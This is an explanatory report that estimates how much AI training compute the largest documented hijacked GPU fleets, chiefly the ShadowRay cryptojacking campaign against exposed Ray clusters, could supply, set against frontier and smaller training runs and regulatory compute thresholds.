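# The largest documented hijacked GPU fleets compared with the compute of frontier AI training

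## What is a hijacked GPU fleet, and how is its computing power converted to FLOP?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the design also suits artificial intelligence, because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. A hijacked GPU fleet is a collection of these chips, usually on many machines with many owners, that an intruder controls without permission. In nearly every documented case, the intruder used the chips to mine cryptocurrency. The same chips could also do the arithmetic of AI training, so this report compares the largest hijacked fleets with the computers companies use to train their models.

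Comparing a hijacked GPU fleet with a frontier training run requires a common unit, and AI researchers use FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations in its training run. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts only the final version of a system and leaves out failed experiments. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

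### Why training takes so many chips

A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that software adjusts slightly after each batch of training examples to improve the model's predictions. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues count the operations used in training by multiplying the operations per example by the number of examples. Each pass through the model takes two operations per connection, and the adjustment step triples that. For a language model, this comes to about six operations per parameter per token (a word or a fragment of one).

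Training a small hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of text takes 6×10^22 FLOP. A single H100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that is now the usual standard of comparison for AI hardware, would need almost five years to do this, and sixty would need about a month. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers, would take one H100 800 years.

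Memory limits also force developers to spread training across many chips. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, and a large model's parameters, together with the working values that training needs for each one, take up many times that much. Developers therefore split the model and the data across chips, which must constantly exchange results. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that this is why frontier developers prefer to put their hardware into large clusters, which are groups of machines (nodes) that work together over a fast network. Links inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the capacity of a home internet connection.

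A hijacked fleet may contain real clusters, but the fleet as a whole is normally a set of scattered machines connected only by the public internet. A FLOP total ignores this and counts a thousand GPUs in a thousand offices the same as a thousand GPUs in one data centre. For this reason alone, the total for a hijacked fleet is a ceiling, with the unknowns set in the attacker's favour, and the true value is probably lower.

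### Why miners want AI servers

Many cryptocurrencies pay new coins to the owner of the first computer to solve a numerical puzzle, which can only be done by very fast trial and error. Cryptojacking is mining on someone else's computer without permission, which avoids the main costs of mining, hardware and electricity. Intruders usually get in with stolen cloud credentials or through management software that the computer's owners left open to the internet.

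An AI server is about the most valuable machine a cryptojacker can find. *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, Oligo Security's report on the best-known case, the ShadowRay campaign, puts the on-demand price of a GPU machine on Amazon's cloud at up to $858,480 a year. The company's researchers add that GPUs were hard to buy at the time and that AI specialists are often not security specialists. The servers also hold passwords, access tokens and private data that an intruder can exploit for profit. Oligo Security sells tools that detect this kind of break-in, which gives it a reason to prefer large numbers but doesn't make its findings wrong. The same is true of most firms that publish on cryptojacking.

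### From chips to FLOP

The conversion is one multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for the chip at full speed. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI gives the example of iGPT-L, an image model whose developer reported roughly 2,500 days of work on one V100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, the V100's peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the result would be 1.1×10^22 FLOP.

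Choosing a utilisation rate requires judgement. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, but said they were uncertain. When Epoch AI measured the rate directly, it found values between 30% and 75% for most types of network. This report uses 40%. Because the formula multiplies its terms, a reader who prefers 30% can reduce every total by a quarter.

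It is easy to get a chip's peak speed wrong by a factor of two, even when reading it off a data sheet. NVIDIA (2023) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, the format that has long been standard in training, with the footnote "With sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that doubles the nominal speed by letting the chip skip part of the work when a set share of a model's parameters are zero. In the data sheet for the older A100, NVIDIA (2021) writes that the feature "more readily benefits AI inference", that is, running a finished model. Ordinary training uses dense grids, in which the chip processes every number, and for those the H100's peak is half the advertised figure. Lockwood's reference notes on the chip list it as 989.4 trillion FLOP/s.

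An H100 performs about 1.4×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour), which is 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds. A year has 8,760 hours, so a GPU-year is about 1.25×10^22 FLOP.

The A100's data sheet lists both the dense figure, 312 trillion FLOP/s, and the sparse one. Oligo Security also found RTX A6000s, which are workstation cards, on a compromised machine. NVIDIA (2022) advertises the A6000 at 309.7 trillion FLOP/s, nearly the same as the A100's dense figure, but according to a footnote, that figure is for sparse calculations. NVIDIA's white paper on the chip family gives 154.8 trillion FLOP/s for dense 16-bit work, about half the A100's speed.

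| Chip | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP per GPU-hour at 40% | FLOP per GPU-year at 40% | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1.4×10^18 | 1.25×10^22 | 1 |
| A100 | 312 | 4.5×10^17 | 3.9×10^21 | 0.32 |
| RTX A6000 | 154.8 | 2.2×10^17 | 2.0×10^21 | 0.16 |

An H100-equivalent is an amount of hardware with the same peak 16-bit speed as one H100. A little over three A100s, or a little over six A6000s, make one.

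If a report names only "H100s", the total may need two smaller corrections. The table uses the speed of the fastest version of the chip, and the version on a standard expansion card is about 24% slower. An H100 can also process 8-bit numbers at twice its 16-bit speed, so a skilled operator who trained in 8-bit format might get up to double the total.

### Which machines count

The number of chips is by far the least certain term, and much of the uncertainty comes from loose terminology. A server is exposed if anyone on the internet can reach it, compromised if an intruder has ever broken into it, and active if the intruder controls it at a given moment. Security reports mix up these meanings, and headlines do so even more.

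Suppose, as an invented example, that a scan finds 10,000 exposed servers running an AI tool. Over one year, intruders break into 2,000 of them. The owners notice after three months on average and wipe the machines, so about 500 are active on any given day. Half of the servers have GPUs, with four A100s each. The intruders hold about 1,000 A100s at a time, which could perform 3.9×10^24 FLOP over the year.

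If all 2,000 compromised servers had four A100s each and the intruders kept them all year, the total would rise to 3.1×10^25 FLOP. Using the 10,000 exposed servers instead would raise it to 1.6×10^26 FLOP, forty times the correct value. The correct value is well below the EU's threshold and the highest estimate is far above it, even though none of the observations were falsified.

In this example, 2,000 is the cumulative count and 500 is the simultaneous count. A cumulative count can still give the right number of GPU-hours if we know how long the intruders held each machine. But a training run needs its chips at the same time, so the simultaneous count is the relevant one for training. Vendors publish it less often because a scan or an intruder's log readily shows how many machines were compromised, but rarely when the intruders lost access to each one.

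### Working back from money

Often no one publishes a GPU count. An estimate then has to start from the fleet's rental value, the victim's cloud bill, or the intruder's mining income.

Rental value is what the hijacked machines would cost to hire. Dividing it by the hire price of one machine gives the number of machines, and multiplying by the GPUs in each gives the number of GPUs. The result depends on which hire price the vendor used. Oligo Security's figure of $858,480 a year, or $98 an hour, is the top of the range. A fleet valued at $10 million a year would have about 12 machines if every machine was priced at that rate, but more than 100 if the vendor used a mix of cheaper machines that averaged a tenth of the price. Assuming the wrong price would cause a smaller error in FLOP than in the machine count, because cheaper machines would probably each hold fewer or weaker GPUs. The conversion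 also depends on whether the rental value covers a year or the length of the break-in, and whether it includes machines that were exposed but not hijacked.

A cloud bill is better evidence, because it records what the provider charged for. Suppose an intruder runs up $100,000 in five days on a stolen account. If a machine with eight GPUs costs $98 an hour, that pays for about 1,020 machine-hours, which is eight or nine machines running around the clock, or roughly 70 GPUs. This estimate assumes that all the money went on GPUs, but newspapers tend to report the total without listing the machines. Intruders also rent ordinary servers, so the true number of GPUs may be zero. Storage and network charges also raise the bill, while discounts lower it.

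Estimating a fleet's size from its mining income takes the most steps of inference. Some mining pools (groups of miners who share their rewards) publish each member's earnings or speed, and with some currencies anyone can inspect the payments to a known wallet. One can use the income to estimate how many puzzle attempts the fleet made per second, and then how many GPUs of a given model that would take. The result is uncertain because coin prices swing, and an intruder may use several wallets or let the machines mine only part of the time. Sometimes the only evidence is a rank. Oligo Security traced one attacker to 148th place among 3,216 miners in a pool, which shows that the operation was successful, but converting that rank into a number of chips would require knowing what hardware the miners ranked nearby were running.

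### Why Monero income says little about GPUs

A worse problem with the mining route is that cryptojackers favour Monero, a currency for which GPUs are of little use. Monero hides the sender, recipient and amount of each payment, which appeals to criminals and also prevents outsiders from inspecting their wallets. Since late 2019 it has used a mining puzzle called RandomX, which its developers designed for ordinary processors (CPUs) to keep out specialised mining hardware.

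For each attempt, RandomX generates a short random program and runs it. The program branches, mixes several kinds of arithmetic and repeatedly reads from unpredictable places in about two gigabytes of memory. CPUs run such programs well because they have large, fast caches and complex circuitry for following one unpredictable sequence of instructions. A GPU gets its speed from applying the same instruction to many numbers in step, which random programs rarely allow. RandomX also doesn't use the GPU circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers, which make GPUs good at AI.

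A server with eight H100s may thus earn hardly more Monero than the same server without them. Monero income reflects CPU cores, so using it to estimate the number of GPUs can undercount a large fleet or count GPUs in machines that have none. Income is a better guide for currencies whose puzzles favour GPUs. The software on a hijacked machine is a clue to which case applies. Oligo Security found both XMRig, which people mostly use to mine Monero on CPUs, and NBMiner, which mines on GPUs.

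The distinction matters because CPUs add so little training compute. An NVIDIA (2020) data sheet compares a server with eight A100s to an ordinary server with two high-end Intel processors. The Intel server reaches 58 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers and the A100 server about 10,000 trillion, a ratio of 172. This is a manufacturer's comparison, and the A100 figure assumes sparsity, which doubles it. Without sparsity the ratio is about 86, so one A100 equals about 11 ordinary servers. On the same measure, an H100 equals about 34. Newer CPUs are faster than the 2020 models, so these numbers are good only to an order of magnitude, but they imply that a thousand hijacked servers without GPUs would amount to about 30 H100s.

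## How much compute do frontier runs and smaller capable runs use?

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Other developers have trained useful language models with less than a thousandth of that compute. A hijacked fleet far too small to train Grok 4 might still be able to train one of these models, so a fair comparison should include smaller runs too.

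### The largest runs

The table converts each run to H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and then to the number of H100s that would finish it in 90 days. Ninety days is a realistic length for a big run. Epoch AI assumed 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025.

| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours (millions) | H100s for 90 days | Origin of the FLOP figure |
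|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 351 | 163,000 | Outside estimate |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6×10^26 | 323 | 150,000 | Outside estimate |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 70 | 32,500 | |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6×10^25 | 46 | 21,500 | Outside estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 27 | 12,400 | Developer |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 15 | 6,800 | Outside estimate |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 7 | 3,250 | |

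A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but not indefinitely. Hardware and training methods improve so quickly that a very long run ends up behind one that started later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. Over nine months, a 10^25 FLOP run would need about 1,080 H100s instead of 3,250.

Meta is the only developer in the table that disclosed its training compute. The other figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which vary in quality. The GPT-4 estimate is based on the hardware and the length of the run. According to unconfirmed but widely repeated reports, OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which works out to 2.1×10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed.

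The evidence for Grok 4 is mostly public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as "often vague". Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. That is well below the 351 million hours in the table, but both numbers can be right if xAI ran the chips at about 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, or did some of the work in the faster 8-bit format.

When a company discloses nothing useful about its hardware, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses that curve to estimate the compute of the closed model. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model trained with 1.0×10^24 FLOP, which the method estimated at 4.6×10^24 FLOP.

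Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute conflict. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP, slightly below the GPT-5 estimate that Rahman cites. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 was the larger run. The hardware estimate supports that claim. Its low end is 40,000 H100s for 90 days, or 1.2×10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so the figure on the list is probably too low by a factor of two or more.

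Evidence is even scarcer for 2026. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, with 33 entries, and the newest closed models may have no reliable public estimate. Ostrovsky's July 2026 overview, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives only an order of magnitude for recent frontier training, about 10^26 FLOP.

Existing hardware could support a much larger run than that. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A little over a fifth of it could perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest run of mid-2026 would be around 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Nobody outside the companies can confirm a run of that size, but Grok 4's training run is very probably no longer the largest.

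Compute is only a rough guide to what these models can do. GPT-4 was the strongest public model when it came out in March 2023, and Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, later roughly matched it. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, with less training compute. Grok 4 used more than seven times the estimated compute of GPT-5, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better.

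All of these models are now well behind the leaders. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the newer reasoning methods. GPT-4's training run is now small for the companies that could repeat it. The largest data center at the end of 2025 could do more than 20 such runs every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

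### Capable models below 10^25 FLOP

Compute figures are more reliable for runs below the frontier, because developers who release open models often publish how they trained them. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. About 37 billion parameters are active for each token, and only those count towards the compute. At six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

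DeepSeek's technical report also gives the GPU time, about 2.8 million hours on H800s. These are a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. The run would have taken 2.3 million hours at 40% utilisation, so DeepSeek got about a third of the 16-bit peak. Meta's published total for Llama 3.1 405B, 30.8 million H100-hours, implies about 35% utilisation. Both experienced teams needed 15% to 20% more GPU time than they would have at the conventional 40%, and an intruder working on unfamiliar machines would be unlikely to do better.

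| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours (millions) | H100s for 90 days | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 7.9×10^24 | 5.5 | 2,600 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3×10^24 | 2.3 | 1,070 | Parameters and tokens |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0×10^24 | 2.1 | 970 | Parameters and tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | up to 3×10^24 | 2.1 | 970 | Developer's GPU-hours |
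| 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 | 0.7 | 325 | |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7.2×10^23 | 0.5 | 230 | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | up to 3×10^23 | 0.2 | 100 | Developer's GPU-hours |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is another mixture-of-experts model. It has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens.

Training compute is harder to estimate for OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models because the company published GPU time, not FLOP. Their model card gives 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b and almost ten times fewer for gpt-oss-20b. At 40% utilisation, the larger model would have taken 3×10^24 FLOP, but this is probably too high. It uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, so that much compute would mean training on around 100 trillion tokens, more than six times as many as DeepSeek used. The chips more likely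 ran well below 40% utilisation. The reported GPU-hours are more reliable for a comparison with hijacked GPUs.

Public compute figures for the leading open models of 2026 are scarce, so this part of the comparison is about a year out of date.

DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b can both write working code and solve difficult mathematical problems, though neither matches the best models of 2026. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b comes close to its own o4-mini on reasoning tests and runs on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

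*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper about the misuse of models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6×10^23 FLOP. Puri also notes that several open models with fewer than 32 billion parameters had overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from competing models. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 could write targeted phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. The smaller models' high rank makes it plausible that they share this skill, but doesn't establish it. Larger models have also been trained outside data centres, as when Covenant-72B's developers trained a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet links.

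Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 assumes a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour. At that price, 10^25 FLOP costs around $14 million and 10^24 FLOP around $1.4 million, not counting experiments.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 come from

Most of the round numbers in these comparisons come from laws. Under Articles 51 and 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must carry out safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Developers above it must publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and they may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. Violations can bring penalties of up to $1 million.

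The 10^26 FLOP threshold appeared earlier in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report larger runs to the government and disclose how they managed cybersecurity and other risks. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, which 33 H100s could perform in 90 days.

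When the order came out, every publicly known model had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3 as the first to cross that threshold, in February 2025, a month after the revocation. The report's median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for the start of 2027 ranged from 10 in a slow scenario to 80 in a fast one. These counts include only notable models with their own new training run, so R1 and DeepSeek-V3 count as one model.

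Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement with much lower limits. As Rahman describes it, the agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under monitoring, and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 would have exceeded the training limit.

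Legislators based these thresholds on compute because developers can calculate it before training starts, and more easily than they can calculate capability. None of the thresholds marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. If a hijacked fleet could perform 10^25 FLOP, its operator could reach the EU's threshold with less than half the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023.

### What the final run leaves out

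All the figures so far describe the run that produced the finished model. Before that run, a developer pays for small experiments, synthetic training data, failed attempts and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the final run with this other spending at three companies.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of models it released. The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The three companies therefore spent roughly four to ten times as much on research and development compute overall as on final runs.

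MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which plausibly cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu also measured dollars, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower than the ratio in dollars.

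Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on research and development compute at $4.1 billion, based on figures reported by The Information. At $2 per H100-hour, that would pay for more than 230,000 H100s running all year.

An intruder wouldn't need to repeat most of this work, because anyone who copies a published recipe can skip many of the experiments that produced it. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs for the same reason. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so the question remains open. For a criminal with a good recipe and some experience, the compute for the final run is a reasonable minimum. A beginner would waste far more compute on failed attempts.

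A developer can also improve a small model by training it on text that a larger model wrote, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. The small model's compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, so it may understate how much a developer starting from nothing would need.

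Training can also include reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and software adjusts it to make successful answers more likely. This follows pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. Developers of reasoning models changed that balance because they found that extra reinforcement learning could improve results at least as much as a similar proportional increase in pre-training.

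Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers one token at a time. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of no more than 20% for this stage, compared with up to 35% for pre-training. A modern reasoning model therefore needs more GPU-hours than one would calculate from its total FLOP at pre-training utilisation. The 3.3×10^24 FLOP figure for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the later reinforcement learning that turned it into R1.

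### Algorithmic progress

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls over time as developers find better training data, network designs and ways to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI's analysis of run lengths uses an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, with a confidence interval from two to six.

That interval becomes very wide over several years. GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP to train. By autumn 2026, three and a half years after its release, threefold annual progress would reduce the compute needed to train an equally good model to about 4.5×10^23 FLOP, or about 145 H100s running for 90 days. Training it in the same time would take about 600 H100s with twofold annual progress and only 13 with sixfold.

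DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, when threefold progress a year would have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-4 to 3.1×10^24 FLOP, and its training used 3.3×10^24. Since DeepSeek-V3 also outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, progress may have been somewhat faster than threefold a year, although any training on text from larger models would also have helped.

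Some published rates are higher but measure something other than training compute. Puri examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. The number of parameters determines how much hardware is needed to run a model. Training compute may hardly fall, because a developer can improve a small model by training it on far more text. Puri acknowledges that some developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which exaggerates the improvement.

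Reasoning methods brought a separate gain, which Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 estimates as a roughly tenfold cut in the pre-training compute needed for the same performance. The estimate is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark. The gain may be much smaller for tasks that depend on knowing many facts, because reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model works through a problem.

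If a hijacked fleet's total speed stayed the same, the time it needed to train a model as good as GPT-4 would fall to about a third each year. Matching the largest runs would take it about five times as long each year, if the trend in training compute continued.

The threefold rate may be too high for runs of the size a fleet could attempt. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large runs more than small ones, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Efficiency therefore improved much more slowly for small models. If the same has been true since 2023, training a new GPT-4 would take more than 145 H100s, perhaps several times as many.

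## How many GPUs did the first ShadowRay campaign control?

Nobody has published a GPU count for the first ShadowRay campaign, in which intruders mined cryptocurrency on other people's AI servers from late 2023 to March 2024. Oligo Security, which discovered and named the campaign, instead published a valuation of almost a billion dollars. That would rent about 9,300 H100s for a year at Amazon's highest price. An estimate based on the number of clusters gives 1,200 to 3,000 much slower GPUs. The lower estimate fits the published observations better, though it depends on a guess about how many GPUs a typical cluster had.

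### Ray and its open interface

Ray is free software that runs Python programs across a cluster of machines. A user submits a job to one machine in the cluster, and Ray divides the work among the others. AI developers use it both to train models and to run finished ones. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

Ray's interface for submitting jobs didn't require a password. This was convenient on a private network, but if a cluster's owner left the interface open to the internet, strangers could run programs on the machines. Bishop Fox, a security firm, reported the problem to Anyscale in August 2023. In November, Anyscale announced fixes for four other weaknesses in Ray but declined to treat this one as a flaw.

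Anyscale called the missing check "a long-standing design decision". The company argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so the owner is responsible for keeping outsiders off the network. According to TechTarget's *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, Anyscale also feared that a built-in check would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect other security measures.

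That argument applies only to owners who had read the documentation, and many evidently hadn't. Oligo Security found that the industry experts it consulted didn't know about the job interface. Its researchers also complained that official guides for one common way of installing Ray encouraged people to leave the interface open. It was predictable that some owners would expose their clusters by accident, whether or not the missing password counts as a flaw.

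The dispute continued after the campaign. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, still labels the entry "Disputed". OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a record in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, carried the same label after an update in August 2026. Ray has offered an optional password-like token since version 2.52.0. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* reports that attackers used the same opening again in 2025.

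The dispute matters for a GPU estimate mainly because it affected how long the break-ins lasted. Many automated security scanners skip disputed entries, so the owner of an open cluster might have received no warning, and an intruder could plausibly have stayed for months.

### What the researchers observed

Oligo Security's post of 26 March 2024 refers to thousands of compromised Ray servers in its title, but to "hundreds of compromised clusters" in its body. Oligo wrote that each cluster had many nodes and that most nodes had GPUs, but it didn't publish the number of nodes or GPUs in any cluster.

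The title and the body are compatible if the average cluster had around ten nodes. However, the researchers also described the thousands of servers as "publicly exposed", which is hard to reconcile with what they told reporters. The company told TechTarget that it had seen around 500 exposed internet addresses, and Avi Lumelsky, one of the researchers, said in Help Net Security's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) that each cluster used one public address. The thousands must then include machines that an intruder could reach only through an exposed one. If there were about 500 exposed clusters and intruders had hijacked only some of them, the number of hijacked clusters was probably in the low hundreds.

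The evidence on hardware is one screenshot of the GPU status of a compromised machine with A6000s, which have about a sixth of an H100's speed. The researchers wrote that most of the GPU models they found were out of stock, but named only the A6000 as an example.

There is also little evidence of how long the intruders had access. Their oldest trace is a command on one Ray cluster, dated 5 September 2023, that opened a remote connection to an outside machine. That was 203 days, or just under seven months, before publication. But the earliest mining program the researchers noticed dated from 21 February 2024, 34 days before publication, and Lumelsky said they had observed hundreds of compromised clusters "in the past three weeks alone". According to the post, the intruders had access to "some" of the machines for seven months, but nobody outside the criminal group knows how long they held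 the others.

MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign to September 2023 through March 2024. The entry cites only the original findings, so it isn't independent confirmation of them.

### Converting the billion dollars

Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth almost a billion dollars. The researchers based this on the clusters they had seen in the preceding weeks but didn't show the calculation. Their previous paragraph gives Amazon's top rental price of $858,480 a year, so they may have multiplied that price or a similar one by a number of machines.

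The rental price of $98 an hour is accurate. The *p5.48xlarge* page on Vantage, a site that tracks cloud prices, lists an Amazon machine with eight H100s at $98.32 an hour. CloudPrice's *p5.48xlarge* page lists a monthly price of $71,773.60, recorded in July 2024, which works out to the same hourly rate. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the machine's 16-bit speed as 8,000 trillion FLOP/s, which is what eight H100s should reach without sparsity.

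At $858,480 each, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of these machines for a year, with about 9,320 H100s between them. Seven months is 5,110 hours, so at 40% utilisation:

9,320 H100s × 5,110 hours × 1.424×10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour ≈ 6.8×10^25 FLOP

That is slightly more than the public estimate for GPT-5 and almost twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It is the upper limit under this reading of the valuation, because it assumes that every machine was the most expensive type and that the intruders held all of them the whole time.

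Other readings of the billion dollars give very different fleet sizes. "Worth" might mean the rent for the seven months of access, and a billion dollars would rent more machines for seven months than for a full year. It might also mean the purchase price, for which the table assumes that a server with eight H100s, including its share of networking and storage, cost $350,000.

| Assumed meaning of the billion | GPUs | H100-equivalents | FLOP in seven months |
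|---|---|---|---|
| A year's rent at $98 an hour per machine | 9,300 H100s | 9,300 | 6.8×10^25 |
| Seven months' rent at $98 an hour per machine | 16,000 H100s | 16,000 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Purchase price at $350,000 per server | 22,900 H100s | 22,900 | 1.7×10^26 |
| A year's rent at $98 an hour, for machines that really held eight A6000s | 9,300 A6000s | 1,500 | 1.1×10^25 |
| A year's rent for A6000s at $0.80 an hour per card | 143,000 A6000s | 22,300 | 1.6×10^26 |

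Replacing the H100s with A6000s can lower or raise the total. If the researchers counted 1,165 machines and mistakenly priced them all as H100 servers, the compute falls to about a sixth. But if they priced A6000s correctly, a billion dollars would have rented far more cards, 143,000 at an assumed $0.80 an hour, or more than 470 for each of 300 clusters. Nothing in the published evidence suggests a fleet of that size.

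The estimate also depends on the seller. Amazon's list price is about $12 per H100-hour, six times the $2 that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. At $2, a billion dollars would rent 57,000 H100s for a year, and in seven months they could perform 4.1×10^26 FLOP, not far short of Grok 4's training run. Prices also change over time. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists the eight-H100 machine at $55.04 an hour in April 2026, which would reduce the cost of renting the same 1,165 machines for a year to about $560 million.

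A valuation compatible with anything from 10^25 to 4×10^26 FLOP is poor evidence of a fleet's size. At the time, Techzine's *Large-scale attack on Ray framework exposes AI security risks* expressed some doubt that the damage figures were relevant, although it also treated the top rental price as the value of the hijacked machines. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* dropped the "might have been" and gave the billion as the estimated value of machines that intruders had compromised.

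### Counting up from the clusters

The alternative is to start with the number of clusters and estimate how many GPUs each one held. This requires four assumptions, and only the first has reasonable support.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked clusters | 300 | "Hundreds" observed, about 500 addresses exposed |
| GPUs per cluster | 4 to 10 | A guess |
| Type of GPU | A6000 | One compromised machine |
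| Time under the intruders' control | 7 months | The oldest known intrusion |

The first ShadowRay campaign controlled an estimated 1,200 to 3,000 A6000s, equivalent to about 190 to 470 H100s. Over seven months at 40% utilisation, they could perform 1.4×10^24 to 3.4×10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is about the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

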